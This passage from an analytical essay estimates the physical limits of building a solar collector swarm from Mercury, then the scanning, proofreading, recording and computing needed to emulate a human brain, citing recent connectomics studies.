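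Mercury's day side reaches about 430°C. If its whole surface were that hot, it could radiate about 10^18 watts. The plan uses ten joules for every joule that lifts material. If the other nine became heat on Mercury, dismantling the planet would produce about 1.6 × 10^31 joules of heat, which would take about 500,000 years to radiate at that temperature. Doing most of the work in four years, as in the paper, would require a surface temperature of about 13,000°C, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun.

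The 31-year schedule is therefore impossible if most of the wasted energy heats the planet. The processing could move into space, where factories can spread out large radiators, and Armstrong and Sandberg describe a factory in orbit. But the launchers would have to stay on Mercury. Even if they wasted only 1% of their energy, the surface would have to reach about 2,100°C, hot enough to melt rock and iron, to radiate that heat away over those four years.

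A better solution might be to send the heat away with the cargo. Heating a kilogram of rock by 1,000°C takes about one megajoule, a ninth of the energy needed to launch it. If launchers wasted less than about a tenth of their energy, the cargo could in principle absorb the waste heat and then cool in space. This would work less well deep inside Mercury, where the material is already very hot. The launchers themselves would also need to stay cool while launching red-hot rock.

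Heat is a serious obstacle to dismantling Mercury within a few decades, but much less of a problem for mining it to build a partial swarm. A limit of 10^18 watts is about 50,000 times humanity's present energy use, so a thousandfold increase in that use would stay far below it. Even if builders held power use on Mercury at this limit, they could launch enough material each year to add new collectors supplying about seven million times humanity's present energy use.

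Mirrors alone could not deliver enough power to Mercury for the paper's schedule, which requires an average of more than 10^23 watts during the last four years. Mirrors cannot heat a target beyond the temperature of the Sun's surface, so they could deliver at most about 5 × 10^21 watts, however many surrounded the planet. Collectors can avoid this limit by turning sunlight into electricity and beaming it down as microwaves. The assumed efficiency of one-third is meant to cover the energy lost in conversion.

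### Orbits, collisions and repairs

A five-year delay leaves plenty of time to spread collectors around the Sun, but a one-month delay does not. Collectors that leave Mercury need a large part of its 88-day orbital period, or extra propellant, to spread out. They could start working near Mercury before reaching their final positions, but they would soon begin to shade each other.

The direct route from Earth to Mercury that uses the least fuel takes about 105 days, and the planets line up for it roughly every four months. A spacecraft then has to slow down using its engines alone, because Mercury has no atmosphere to brake against. The European and Japanese BepiColombo mission saved fuel by flying past planets nine times, but its route takes about eight years. One square kilometer of Forethought's light panels would weigh about 1,200 tonnes, which is only 12 Starship loads to low Earth orbit.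 Landing them on Mercury would take many more launches to carry propellant, and the mining equipment and launchers would add more weight.

The collectors must avoid hitting each other in orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this manageable because suitable arrangements of orbits exist and collectors have plenty of power for small corrections. Experience near Earth is encouraging. SpaceX's satellites make over 300,000 automatic avoidance maneuvers a year, and Forethought finds no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of operation.

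But a complete swarm would be far larger than anything this experience covers. If each collector had an area of one square kilometer, the swarm would contain about 42 quadrillion of them. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of being destroyed in a collision, about 42 million would be lost annually. The collectors would orbit the Sun at about 48 kilometers per second, so fragments could badly damage others on crossing orbits. A swarm that captured 1% of the Sun's light would leave much more room between collectors.

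The lightest collectors would also be the hardest to keep in place. The force of sunlight on a reflective iron film a thousandth of a millimeter thick would be nearly a fifth as strong as the Sun's gravitational pull on it, so designers would have to allow for this force when choosing orbits. Collectors could also tilt to steer with it, without using propellant.

As with Binder's solar film, failures would do little harm while the swarm was growing. Ordinary silicon panels in low orbit lose about 8% of their output a year in Forethought's model, and SpaceX's satellites last about five years. If a fifth of all collectors failed each year, the doubling time in the Mercury plan would increase by little more than a week. Once the swarm stopped growing, however, the same failure rate would require about 3 × 10^19 tonnes of replacements a year, almost half the mass of the Moon. Unless collectors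 lasted much longer, or machines could repair or recycle the old ones in space, the completed swarm would soon lose most of its capacity.

### Whether machines could copy themselves fast enough

Armstrong and Sandberg's model includes energy and collectors, but not the mines, factories and launchers needed to make and deploy the collectors. These would have to double every eight or nine months, as fast as the collectors. Binder's estimated doubling times for an automated economy on Earth, about four to 14 months with fast construction, suggest that this rate is not absurd. However, his economy could draw on every existing industry, while a colony on Mercury would have to make nearly everything itself from metal and silicate rock.

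It is also unclear when such machines will exist. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and that any task people can perform can be automated. They expect self-replicating machines within "the next few millennia", so their paper is evidence about how fast a swarm could grow, not how soon anyone could start one.

Detailed designs for self-replicating machines go back to 1980, when NASA studied a lunar factory that could build copies of itself. That year, Robert Freitas also designed an interstellar probe whose replicator would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself. If replicators on Mercury were that slow, 55 doublings would take over 27,000 years. Freitas' probe would take so long mainly because it would have to collect fuel for a fusion engine, and a solar-powered machine on Mercury would not need that fuel.

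A colony might grow faster by importing parts from Earth that are light but extremely hard to make, such as computer chips, while local factories made panels, cables and frames. This works only if imports are a tiny share of the total mass. Reaching 1,000 times humanity's present energy use would take about 26 billion tonnes of Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors. At SpaceX's target launch rate, putting a millionth of that mass into low Earth orbit would take about nine days, and a thousandth would take about 24 years.

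## Scanning a human brain

The first upload needs only one scan, but that scan has to cover about 86 billion neurons and the synapses that connect them. The thinnest parts of a neuron are only tens of nanometers wide, about a thousandth of the width of a human hair. So far, researchers have imaged about one-millionth of a human brain in enough detail to show parts this small.

### Preserving and imaging the tissue

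Brain tissue starts to break down within minutes of losing its blood supply, so a scan has to begin with preservation. With mice, researchers usually pump a chemical fixative through the heart, and the blood vessels carry it to the whole brain. The fixative locks proteins in place and kills the mouse. Fixed tissue can be stored for as long as necessary, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, so people could preserve a brain years before anyone could scan it.

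Nearly all existing maps come from electron microscopes, which can show much finer detail than light microscopes. Technicians first stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to image the stained tissue. A machine can cut the sample into extremely thin slices, collect them on a tape and image each one. Alternatively, a microscope can image the top of a solid block before a blade shaves off that layer to expose the next one for imaging.

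A human brain is about 15 centimeters long, so cutting it into 30-nanometer slices would produce about five million slices. Each would be as wide as the brain, while today's samples are about a millimeter across. Engineers would probably have to cut the brain into small blocks first and later match up the neurons on either side of each cut.

Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons and synapses clearly, but only in shades of gray. They show very little about which neurotransmitters a neuron releases or which receptors and ion channels it has. Two synapses that look the same in these images can behave differently.

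Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of using a more powerful microscope. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer together than 200 to 300 nanometers, which is too coarse for tracing axons, the thin fibers that carry a neuron's output. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, got around this by swelling mouse brain tissue to about 16 times its normal width:

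1. They fixed the brain, sliced it, and attached chemical anchors to its proteins.
2. They formed a water-absorbing gel inside the tissue, and the anchors bound the proteins to the gel.
3. They loosened the tissue with heat and chemicals, then let the gel swell about fourfold. At this stage they could add antibodies that mark particular proteins.
4. They added a second gel to stop the tissue from shrinking and a third to expand it again.
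5. They stained all the proteins with a fluorescent dye and imaged the tissue with a standard light microscope.

This gave an effective resolution of about 20 nanometers across and 50 nanometers in depth. The tissue also expands to about 4,000 times its original volume, so a 1.2-liter human brain would become almost five cubic meters of gel.

To test the images, two people traced 37 stretches of axon with a total length of 0.88 millimeters, without seeing a fluorescent marker that showed the correct path. They took a wrong path once. One mistake is too few to give a reliable error rate, but at that rate a neuron with 10 centimeters of axon would contain over 100 mistakes. In a similar test, they found 90% of the dendritic spines, the small bumps where neurons receive many of their signals. That may be too few if an emulation needs nearly every synapse.

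The main advantage of expansion microscopy is that antibodies can show where particular receptors and ion channels are. But each round of imaging shows only a few proteins, and researchers have to choose them in advance. If an emulation turned out to need data on a protein that nobody had stained, the scan would not contain it.

X-rays could eventually be faster because they pass through thick tissue, so fewer slices would be needed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that X-ray microscopes have reached a resolution finer than 40 nanometers, but only under special laboratory conditions. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) describes the first X-ray images of cells in expanded tissue. The images show cell bodies but not yet the fibers that connect them.

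### Tracing neurons and correcting mistakes

Software has to work out which parts of the images belong to which neuron. Google's flood-filling networks start from one pixel and keep adding others that seem to belong to the same object. Its newer system, PATHFINDER, joins short pieces into whole neurons and rejects combinations with implausible shapes.

The software makes two kinds of mistakes. A split error breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge error joins parts of different neurons. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz et al., 2025) explains that merge errors usually take more work to fix, so engineers often tune the software to make more split errors. In the male fruit fly's nervous system, software produced about 90 million pieces from roughly 166,000 neurons.

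People then have to correct the result, a job known as proofreading. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that correcting the map of the female fly brain took an estimated 33 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 28 minutes for each of the brain's 140,000 neurons. A mouse neuron is much larger and can take 40 hours or more, according to Asimov Press.

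Protein barcodes could make many of these corrections unnecessary. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes a method from the nonprofit E11 Bio that uses genetic instructions to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 protein tags. Each tag is either present or absent, so there are 2^18, or 262,144, possible combinations. Antibodies make the tags visible under expansion microscopy. Two nearby fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if the fiber between them is hard to see.

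If every combination were equally likely, about 37% of the 120,000 neurons in a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex would still share a barcode with another neuron there. This would cause confusion only where the fibers of neurons with the same barcode ran close together. E11 Bio hopes to increase the number of combinations to millions or billions.

A bigger problem for uploading is that neurons have to make the barcodes while they are alive. Someone who wanted a barcoded scan would first need gene therapy that reached nearly every neuron in the brain. Barcodes also couldn't help with scanning brains already preserved without them.

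AI can already do some of the correction. Huang and colleagues trained software on past human decisions and used it to attach 200,000 loose fragments to neurons in the male fly map. They estimate that this would have taken a person four years. They accepted only matches above a threshold with an expected error rate under 3%. But these additions raised the share of synapses with both partners identified by only 1.3 percentage points, and the team does not expect manual correction to disappear soon.

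General-purpose AI is not yet good at this work without special training. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested models on the kinds of images that proofreaders use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored between 57% and 76% on finding split and merge errors, where guessing would score 50%. Both companies have since released stronger models.

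Smaller open models did much better after training on hundreds of thousands of expert decisions from *ConnectomeBench2*, a dataset by Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026). The best scored 95% on split errors and 91% on merge errors. Models trained on a smaller set with only mouse and fly images did worse on human tissue, with top scores of 85% and 77%.

Correcting a map of a human brain with 95% accuracy would still leave about 90 billion mistakes. The female fly map took about three million edits, or 21 per neuron. At the same rate, a human brain would need about 1.8 trillion edits, and 5% of them would be wrong. Software could reduce the number of mistakes by checking doubtful cases several times, but some images may not contain enough information to settle them.

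### What researchers have mapped so far

The largest complete map covers the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which have over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced its publication in September, after a decade of work by Google and the Janelia Research Campus. A mouse brain has about 420 times as many neurons as this map.

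| Animal | Neurons in the brain | State of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | About ten complete maps |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete, corrected maps of both sexes |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Several whole brains imaged, with a fully corrected map on the way |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter of cortex, or 0.2% of the brain, mostly uncorrected |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimeter of cortex, with 104 of roughly 16,000 cells fully corrected |

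Scans of mammal brains will probably remain partial for several more years. A US government program aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's.

### What a map costs

The first roundworm map, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent larval zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. For a human brain, that price would give

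86 billion neurons × $100 = $8.6 trillion

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) projects that the cost per neuron will fall to about $1 by 2030, which would bring the total for a human brain to about $86 billion. But the cost has halved only about every five years since 1986, and at that pace it would take about 35 more years to fall from $100 to $1.

The $100 figure is also too low for a human brain with present methods, because human neurons are much larger than a fly's. A human brain has about 30 times as much tissue per neuron. Asimov Press estimates the cost of correction alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

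The most detailed estimate for a mammal is in a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, which expected mapping a whole mouse brain to take up to 17 years. The table combines figures from Asimov Press, Payne and Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*.

| Stage | Estimated cost for a mouse | Time or labor | What AI could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200 million to $300 million | 20 electron microscopes for five years | Very little |
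| Aligning images and tracing neurons | $800 million | Two years | Most of the cost, if better software needs less computing |
| Correcting mistakes | $7 billion to $21 billion | About 100,000 person-years | Nearly all of it |

Correction makes up about 86% to 95% of the cost of mapping a mouse brain, while imaging makes up only 1% to 4%. AI could therefore make the map many times cheaper without making imaging any faster.

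This has already begun to happen. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that reducing PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4% would save 157 person-years of correction work on a mouse brain. That implies a total of about 3,600 person-years, less than 4% of Wellcome's estimate. Asimov Press gives a correction speed of 67,200 cubic micrometers per hour with PATHFINDER, which implies about 3,700 person-years.

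Asimov Press now thinks mapping a mouse brain could take about five years and $100 million, using PATHFINDER, barcodes and expansion microscopy. This looks optimistic, because Wellcome's figures imply a cost of $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, so 3,600 person-years of correction would still cost $250 million to $750 million. To reach $100 million, barcodes or better software would have to remove most of that work. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) also suggests that a mouse brain might soon be within reach, but Januszewski and Rieger still describe whole mammalian brains as far out of reach.

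At the same speed, correcting a human brain scan would take about nine million person-years. If AGI could do a proofreader's job at human speed on one H100 chip, as in Epoch AI's example, ten million chips running day and night would finish in about two and a half months. Specialized software could probably do most of the work with far less computing power.

### Storing the images

Images of a whole human brain would take up about one zettabyte (10^21 bytes) if each cube of tissue 10 nanometers across were stored as one byte. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The finished wiring map would take up only a few petabytes, hundreds of thousands of times less than the images.

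Payne estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost over $1 billion. At the same rate, storing those of a human brain would cost over $2 trillion. Compression can shrink images up to 128-fold, and computers could trace neurons as the images arrive and then delete the images. But deleting them would be risky, because nobody could scan the same brain again if better software later revealed errors in the tracing.

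### How long a scan would take after AGI

With tracing and correction automated, scanning time would depend mainly on chemistry and the number of microscopes. Tavakoli and colleagues imaged about 0.00095 cubic millimeters of original tissue in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running all year could image about 1.3 cubic millimeters. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, so imaging all of it would take roughly 940,000 microscope-years.

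The ExA-SPIM, a microscope that lights up a thin sheet of tissue at a time, collects image data about 56 times as fast, but its resolution is not yet high enough to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with the resolution of Tavakoli's method, scanning a human brain would take about 17,000 microscope-years. Scaling up Wellcome's mouse estimate gives about 240,000 microscope-years with electron microscopes.

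The imaging time is the number of microscope-years divided by the number of microscopes:

| Microscopes | Fast expansion microscopes (not yet available) | Electron microscopes | Tavakoli's method as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 years | 240 years | 940 years |
| 17,000 | 1 year | 14 years | 55 years |
| 68,000 | 3 months | 3.5 years | 14 years |
| 204,000 | 1 month | 14 months | 4.6 years |

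Each extra round of staining and imaging would take as long as the first, so three rounds would take three times as long as one, or require three times as many microscopes to finish in the same time.

More microscopes cannot speed up the chemistry, because gels have to set and chemicals have to soak into the tissue. Each block would take four or five days to prepare, and preparing the whole brain would take at least several weeks. Thinner blocks would soak faster, since soaking time rises with roughly the square of the thickness, but they would create more cuts for the software to trace across.

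Seventeen thousand fast microscopes would cost about $3 billion to $4 billion, at $175,000 to $250,000 each. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year, so production would have to grow a great deal first. Dividing the brain into one-millimeter cubes would produce 1.2 million blocks. Each would need about an hour and a half of handling, for a total of about 900 person-years of work, which people or robots could do.

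Researchers would also need to test the whole process on animals, because a mistake on a human brain would be permanent. Ruining even one block in a thousand would destroy more than twice the volume of a mouse brain. Tests on mice would need little equipment. At the faster speed, about 85 microscopes could image a mouse brain in a month, so each round of testing might take two months, including the chemistry.

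Two examples show how much the total depends on work before the scan:

- In a fast case, six rounds of mouse tests take a year while factories build 68,000 microscopes. Preparing the first tissue takes a month and imaging takes three. The scan is finished 16 months after AGI.
- In a slow case, researchers need three years to develop a reliable method, and factories then take two years to build 17,000 microscopes. Preparation and imaging take 13 months. The scan is finished a little over six years after AGI.

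These are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they suggest that scanning alone doesn't rule out an upload within five years of AGI. The schedule in *AI 2027*, where uploading arrives about ten months after superintelligence, is much harder to meet. Even if the scan took only four months, about six would be left for tests and microscope production. Researchers would also have to turn the scan into a working model within those ten months.

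Max Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press essay, doubts that AI would speed up the whole process so much. He points to dozens of interdependent steps and to skills that people learn only through years of handling tissue. His optimistic estimate for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, with an error margin of another 20 to 50 years. The need to handle tissue physically is a good reason to expect delays, but much of his concern is about skills and coordination, which AGI might improve.

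### Whether the scan has to destroy the brain

Every method that can map synapses across a whole brain destroys it, and better versions of today's medical scanners probably wouldn't change this. The best MRI scans of living brains show details about 100 micrometers across. In mouse cortex, a cube that size contains about 120 neurons and 500,000 synapses.

Making MRI fine enough would be very difficult because smaller volumes of tissue produce weaker signals. The signal from a cube of tissue 20 nanometers across is about 125 billion times weaker than that from a cube 100 micrometers across, and repeating the scan 100 times makes it only ten times clearer. Light microscopes can see details of about a micrometer in a living brain, but only to a depth of about a millimeter, because tissue scatters light.

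X-rays can pass through a whole head, but the radiation dose needed rises with roughly the fourth power of the improvement in resolution. Going from half a millimeter, typical of a hospital scan, to 20 nanometers would multiply the dose by about 4 × 10^17. Stains could improve the contrast and reduce the dose, but not nearly enough for a person to survive the scan.

A nondestructive scan would therefore probably need tiny devices that could reach nearly every synapse, measure it up close and send out the results. The gaps between brain cells are mostly tens of nanometers wide, so the devices would have to be extremely small or push cells aside without damaging them. They would also have to avoid overheating the brain or provoking the immune system. Nobody has a working design for such a device.

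Sending out the data might be easier. If the devices did the tracing themselves and sent only a finished map of about three petabytes, a year-long scan would need to transmit about 100 megabytes per second. Sending the raw images instead would take over 30 terabytes per second.

A living brain would also keep changing during the scan. Synapses change every day as people form memories, so a map that took a year to make would show different parts of the brain at different times. The devices would have to work quickly or keep updating their earlier measurements. Chemical preservation avoids this problem because it stops the whole brain at nearly the same moment.

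## Turning a scan into a working emulation

A finished scan shows how neurons connect but not how they behave. Researchers have had a wiring map of the roundworm's roughly 300 neurons since 1986, but no model yet reproduces everything the worm does.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Two neurons with the same connections can respond differently to the same input. Their activity also depends on:

- how strongly each synapse affects the next neuron
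- the receptors at each synapse, which help determine whether a signal excites or inhibits the neuron
- ion channels, the pores that control how easily a neuron fires and in what pattern
- gap junctions, direct electrical links between neurons that are about 2 nanometers wide and often missing from maps
- neuropeptides and hormones, which can change the activity of many neurons for seconds or hours
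- glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells
- the rules by which synapses change with use, without which an emulation could form no new memories

In one experiment, researchers activated neurons in worms with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often took different routes from those the wiring map predicted, because neurons also communicate outside synapses. The worm may be an extreme case, since it seems to use this kind of communication unusually heavily.

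Researchers can estimate some of the missing information from a neuron's shape. One team measured synapse strength in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same tissue with an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. This is encouraging for estimating synapse strength, but it provides little information about ion channels or learning rules.

### How much detail is enough

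Nobody knows which of these details an emulation needs, and the answer has a huge effect on the computing and data required.

| Level of detail | Calculations per neuron per millisecond | What the scan has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple spiking neurons | 4 to 40 | Wiring and synapse strengths |
| Neurons with ion channels | A few hundred to over 1,000 | Also the types and amounts of ion channels |
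| Neurons divided into compartments | Several to thousands of times more | Also each neuron's shape and the position of its channels |
| Individual atoms | Too many to simulate even one neuron for a useful time | The arrangement of its molecules |

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 calculations per second. One H100 chip can reach the lower figure, but the higher one would require ten billion clusters of 100,000 H100s each.

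The level of detail also affects how long the scan takes. Suppose an emulation needs the positions of 20 proteins, and each round of expansion microscopy shows three of them. The scan then takes seven rounds, so the 17,000 fast microscopes considered earlier would take seven years instead of one. Researchers have already imaged more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain, so the main difficulty is scale.

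How much detail an emulation needs probably depends on what it is for. Hormones might hardly matter for reproducing a reflex but matter a lot for reproducing someone's temperament. The most direct way to find out which details matter is to build a good model of a small animal's brain, remove one detail at a time and see when the model's predictions fail. This requires recordings of the animal's brain to check the predictions against.

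### Recording a living brain

In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual neurons and individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal.

| Animal | Widest recording of separate neurons | Fastest large recording |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About half of all neurons, about twice a second | The same |
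| Larval zebrafish | About 80% of the brain, once a second | A quarter to a third of the brain, 200 times a second, in one fish |
| Fruit fly | The upper third of the brain, about ten times a second | The whole brain, 28 times a second, but too blurred to separate every neuron |
| Mouse | About 1 million of 70 million neurons, twice a second | Over 300 neurons, 400 times a second |
| Human | About 100 neurons, for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery | The same, with single spikes visible |

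The widest recordings use proteins that glow when calcium enters an active neuron. The glow changes too slowly to show every spike, and with one image per second nobody can tell which of two neurons fired first. The faster zebrafish recording tracked voltage instead. It came closest to the 90% standard, but would have to cover about three times as many neurons to meet it.

Work published since then suggests that a large gap remains, at least in flies. In August, Brunton, Abe and colleagues wrote in *The digital sphinx* (2026) that many properties of individual neurons and synapses were still unmeasured. In November, Liu's *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) listed excitability, the strength of each synaptic contact and the speed of learning among the things fly modelers still have to choose themselves.

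Mammals are much harder to record because light microscopes cannot image deep into living brain tissue, so they cannot record most of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think a complete recording of a human brain at this level may never be possible. An upload would therefore have to rely on what researchers can infer from the scan.

### What animal models have predicted

Even with incomplete recordings, models have made some good predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues review these examples.

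| Model | Built from | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, BAAIWorm (2024) | 136 detailed neurons and a simulated body | Recorded activity and crawling | Similar activity and a realistic zigzag crawl, but no other behavior |
| Worm, activity only (2024) | Recordings from 284 worms, without wiring | Later activity in the same recordings | Good predictions for up to about 20 seconds |
| Zebrafish brainstem (2024) | Wiring of about 3,000 neurons from one fish | Responses to eye position in 20 fish | Predicted the typical range of responses |
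| Zebrafish brain (2025) | Two hours of recordings from one fish | Activity during a task left out of training | Better one step ahead than over longer periods |
| Fly vision (2024) | Wiring, plus training to detect motion | Known responses of motion-sensing neurons | Reproduced the main ones |
| Fly brain (2024) | Wiring of 127,400 neurons | 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming | 91% correct |
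| Mouse visual cortex (2020) | About 230,000 neurons with estimated wiring | Responses to moving patterns | Some successful predictions, but a later test led researchers to change the connections |
| Mouse visual cortex (2025) | 900 minutes of recordings | Responses to new videos | More accurate after combining data from eight mice |

The fly brain result is the best evidence that wiring alone can predict a lot. Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled each neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. They took the number of synapses in each connection from the map and used software to estimate whether each neuron excited or inhibited others. They fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and used the same value throughout the brain.

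However, the team chose that number using the feeding circuit, which was also one of the circuits it tested. In the model, no neuron fires until something stimulates it, whereas real brains are active all the time. Feeding and grooming are unusually well-understood behaviors, and the test didn't cover anything an individual fly had learned.

### The virtual fly of 2026

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes an attempt to give Shiu's model a body. In March, the startup, where Shiu now works, released a video of a simulated fly that follows taste cues to food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The brain emulation group Carboncopies says Eon's chief executive seemingly confirmed that the company had uploaded a fly, but *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disputes that claim.

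The program exchanges signals between the brain model and the body every 15 milliseconds. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from its brain to its body, but the program uses only a handful. Two kinds steer the fly, another sets its walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly the brain's signals affect the body. Visual signals also enter the brain model, but they barely influence behavior.

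The connectome therefore helps determine when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but has very little effect on how it walks. Eon Systems acknowledges most of these limits and says the demonstration does not prove that wiring is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behavior. The model also largely leaves out hunger, hormones and learning.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a preprint showed that a realistic walk proves little, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Brunton and colleagues had connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They fed signals from the body's 148 sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, even though worms have no legs and their wiring cannot contain instructions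 for using them. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well in place of the connectome, because all the learning happened in the network they added.

Their result means that lifelike movement is poor evidence that a model works like the animal's brain. It does not show that the connectome in Eon's fly is useless, since Eon used sensory and command neurons with known roles.

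A connectome can even learn tasks unrelated to the animal. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) trained a network with a fly's wiring and one adjustable value per connection on sums such as 38 + 45. With so many values to adjust, success reveals little about what the wiring does in a fly. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) instead leaves the connectome untrained.

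### Comparing real and scrambled wiring

A better way to test whether wiring matters is to scramble it and see whether the model gets worse, but even this can mislead. Modelers often adjust the unmeasured properties until the real wiring works, then use the same settings for the scrambled wiring, which puts the scrambled version at a disadvantage. Liu compared this approach with tuning each version separately, and with tuning each separately while limiting the settings to values that fit measurements of real flies.

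In a model of how flies learn smells, memory accuracy under the first two approaches was 0.09 higher with the real wiring between memory cells and output neurons than with a scrambled version. When Liu limited the settings to realistic values, accuracy was 0.09 lower with the real wiring. The result reversed because of the share of one cell type among the active memory cells. Imaging suggests that this share is about 44%, and at that level the model with real wiring could not learn at all. Real flies do learn, so the model must be wrong.

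Other conclusions held in every comparison. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning, and the real layout of the fly's compass circuit was necessary for a stable sense of direction. Wiring clearly matters for some functions, but a model can perform well for reasons other than the ones its builders propose.

### Learning the missing rules from small animals

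Zanichelli and colleagues suggest using small animals to learn how a neuron's structure determines its behavior, then applying the same rules to larger brains. A program that ended with a human upload might go like this:

1. Record the brain of a worm, fish or fly while switching neurons on and off with light.
2. Preserve and scan the same animal, with labels for important proteins.
3. Train an AI to predict how each neuron and synapse behaves from its shape and proteins.
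4. Test the predictions on new animals, then on mice and on living slices of human brain removed during surgery.
5. Apply the rules to a human scan, and use machine learning to adjust whatever remains unknown.

The second step matters because scientists rarely have both a recording and a map of the same brain. The team that made the 2025 zebrafish recordings plans to provide both for one fish. In flies, the wiring map makes the first step much easier. It shows that only about 0.01% of neuron pairs connect directly, which leaves about 2 million possible influences to measure instead of 20 billion.

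The last step is the riskiest. If someone had a 1,024-electrode implant like Neuralink's for a year before the scan, sampling each electrode 200 times a second would yield about 6.5 trillion measurements. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so nearly everything specific to an individual synapse would have to come from the scan.

Different settings can also fit the same data equally well. Liu notes that two groups of the fly vision models had almost identical average errors, even though one type of motion-sensing neuron preferred opposite directions in the two groups. An AI emulating a human brain might fill the gaps with values typical of people in general. The emulation could then be intelligent and articulate without being much like the person whose brain was scanned.

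Mistakes in the scan would add to the problem. Liu cites research on the fly's compass circuit in which two reconstructions could differ as much as two flies do, enough to break some trained models.

### Which steps have to wait for biology

AI could greatly speed up fitting and simulation, but recording a living animal takes as long as the behavior lasts. Researchers can still save time by recording many animals at once. The activity-only worm model would need data from about 8,400 worms to predict activity two minutes ahead. At 16 minutes per worm, recording them would take about three months with one microscope, or less than a day with 100.

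This works less well when all the data have to come from one animal. Spending 30 seconds activating each of a zebrafish larva's 100,000 neurons would take 35 days, but the larva's brain usually stays transparent enough for only one or two weeks. Researchers would have to divide the work among several fish, whose brains differ.

Studying development and long-term memory takes longer. A mouse's brain takes about 15 weeks to reach its full number of neurons, and finding out how a mouse stores a year-old memory takes at least a year. Elderly people already have decades-old memories, but nobody recorded their brains while those memories formed.

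### Computing power

Running an emulation would probably be limited by memory and communication between chips rather than by arithmetic. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3 million to 4 million calculations per second for each neuron. Applying the same figures to 86 billion human neurons gives

memory: 86 billion × 15 to 30 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

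calculations: 86 billion × 0.3 to 4 million ≈ 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 per second

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and performs about 10^15 calculations per second. At full efficiency, 26 to 340 of them could do the arithmetic, but storing the model would take 16,000 to 32,000. These numbers are only a rough guide, because human and mouse neurons differ.

The chips would also have to exchange signals constantly, because one neuron can send spikes to thousands of others. Every two years over the past two decades, peak computing speed has tripled, while the speed of connections between chips has risen only 1.4-fold. At those rates, computing would become 243 times faster in ten years, but communication only about five times faster. Programs that update a synapse only when a spike arrives could cut the number of calculations by a factor of 100 or more, though they help less when many neurons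 fire at once.

Researchers have already simulated networks as large as a human brain, with major simplifications:

- In 2021 a Japanese team simulated 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum on a supercomputer, at 1/578 of real speed. It estimated the wiring from average connection patterns, and tested the model on a reflex that moves the eyes.
- A later Chinese simulation had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain.

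The second simulation had less than half as many synapses as the lowest estimate for a human brain. It had under five bytes of memory per synapse, enough to store about one number. Its wiring came from brain scans that divided the brain into cubes three millimeters wide, each containing about 2 million neurons. The simulated activity had a correlation of 0.75 with brain scans across the cortex, but the team had used such scans to adjust the model.

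At that speed, simulating one day would take two to four months, so checking an upload's memory or personality would be very slow. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) adds that large spiking models are much harder to fit to an individual than simpler ones.

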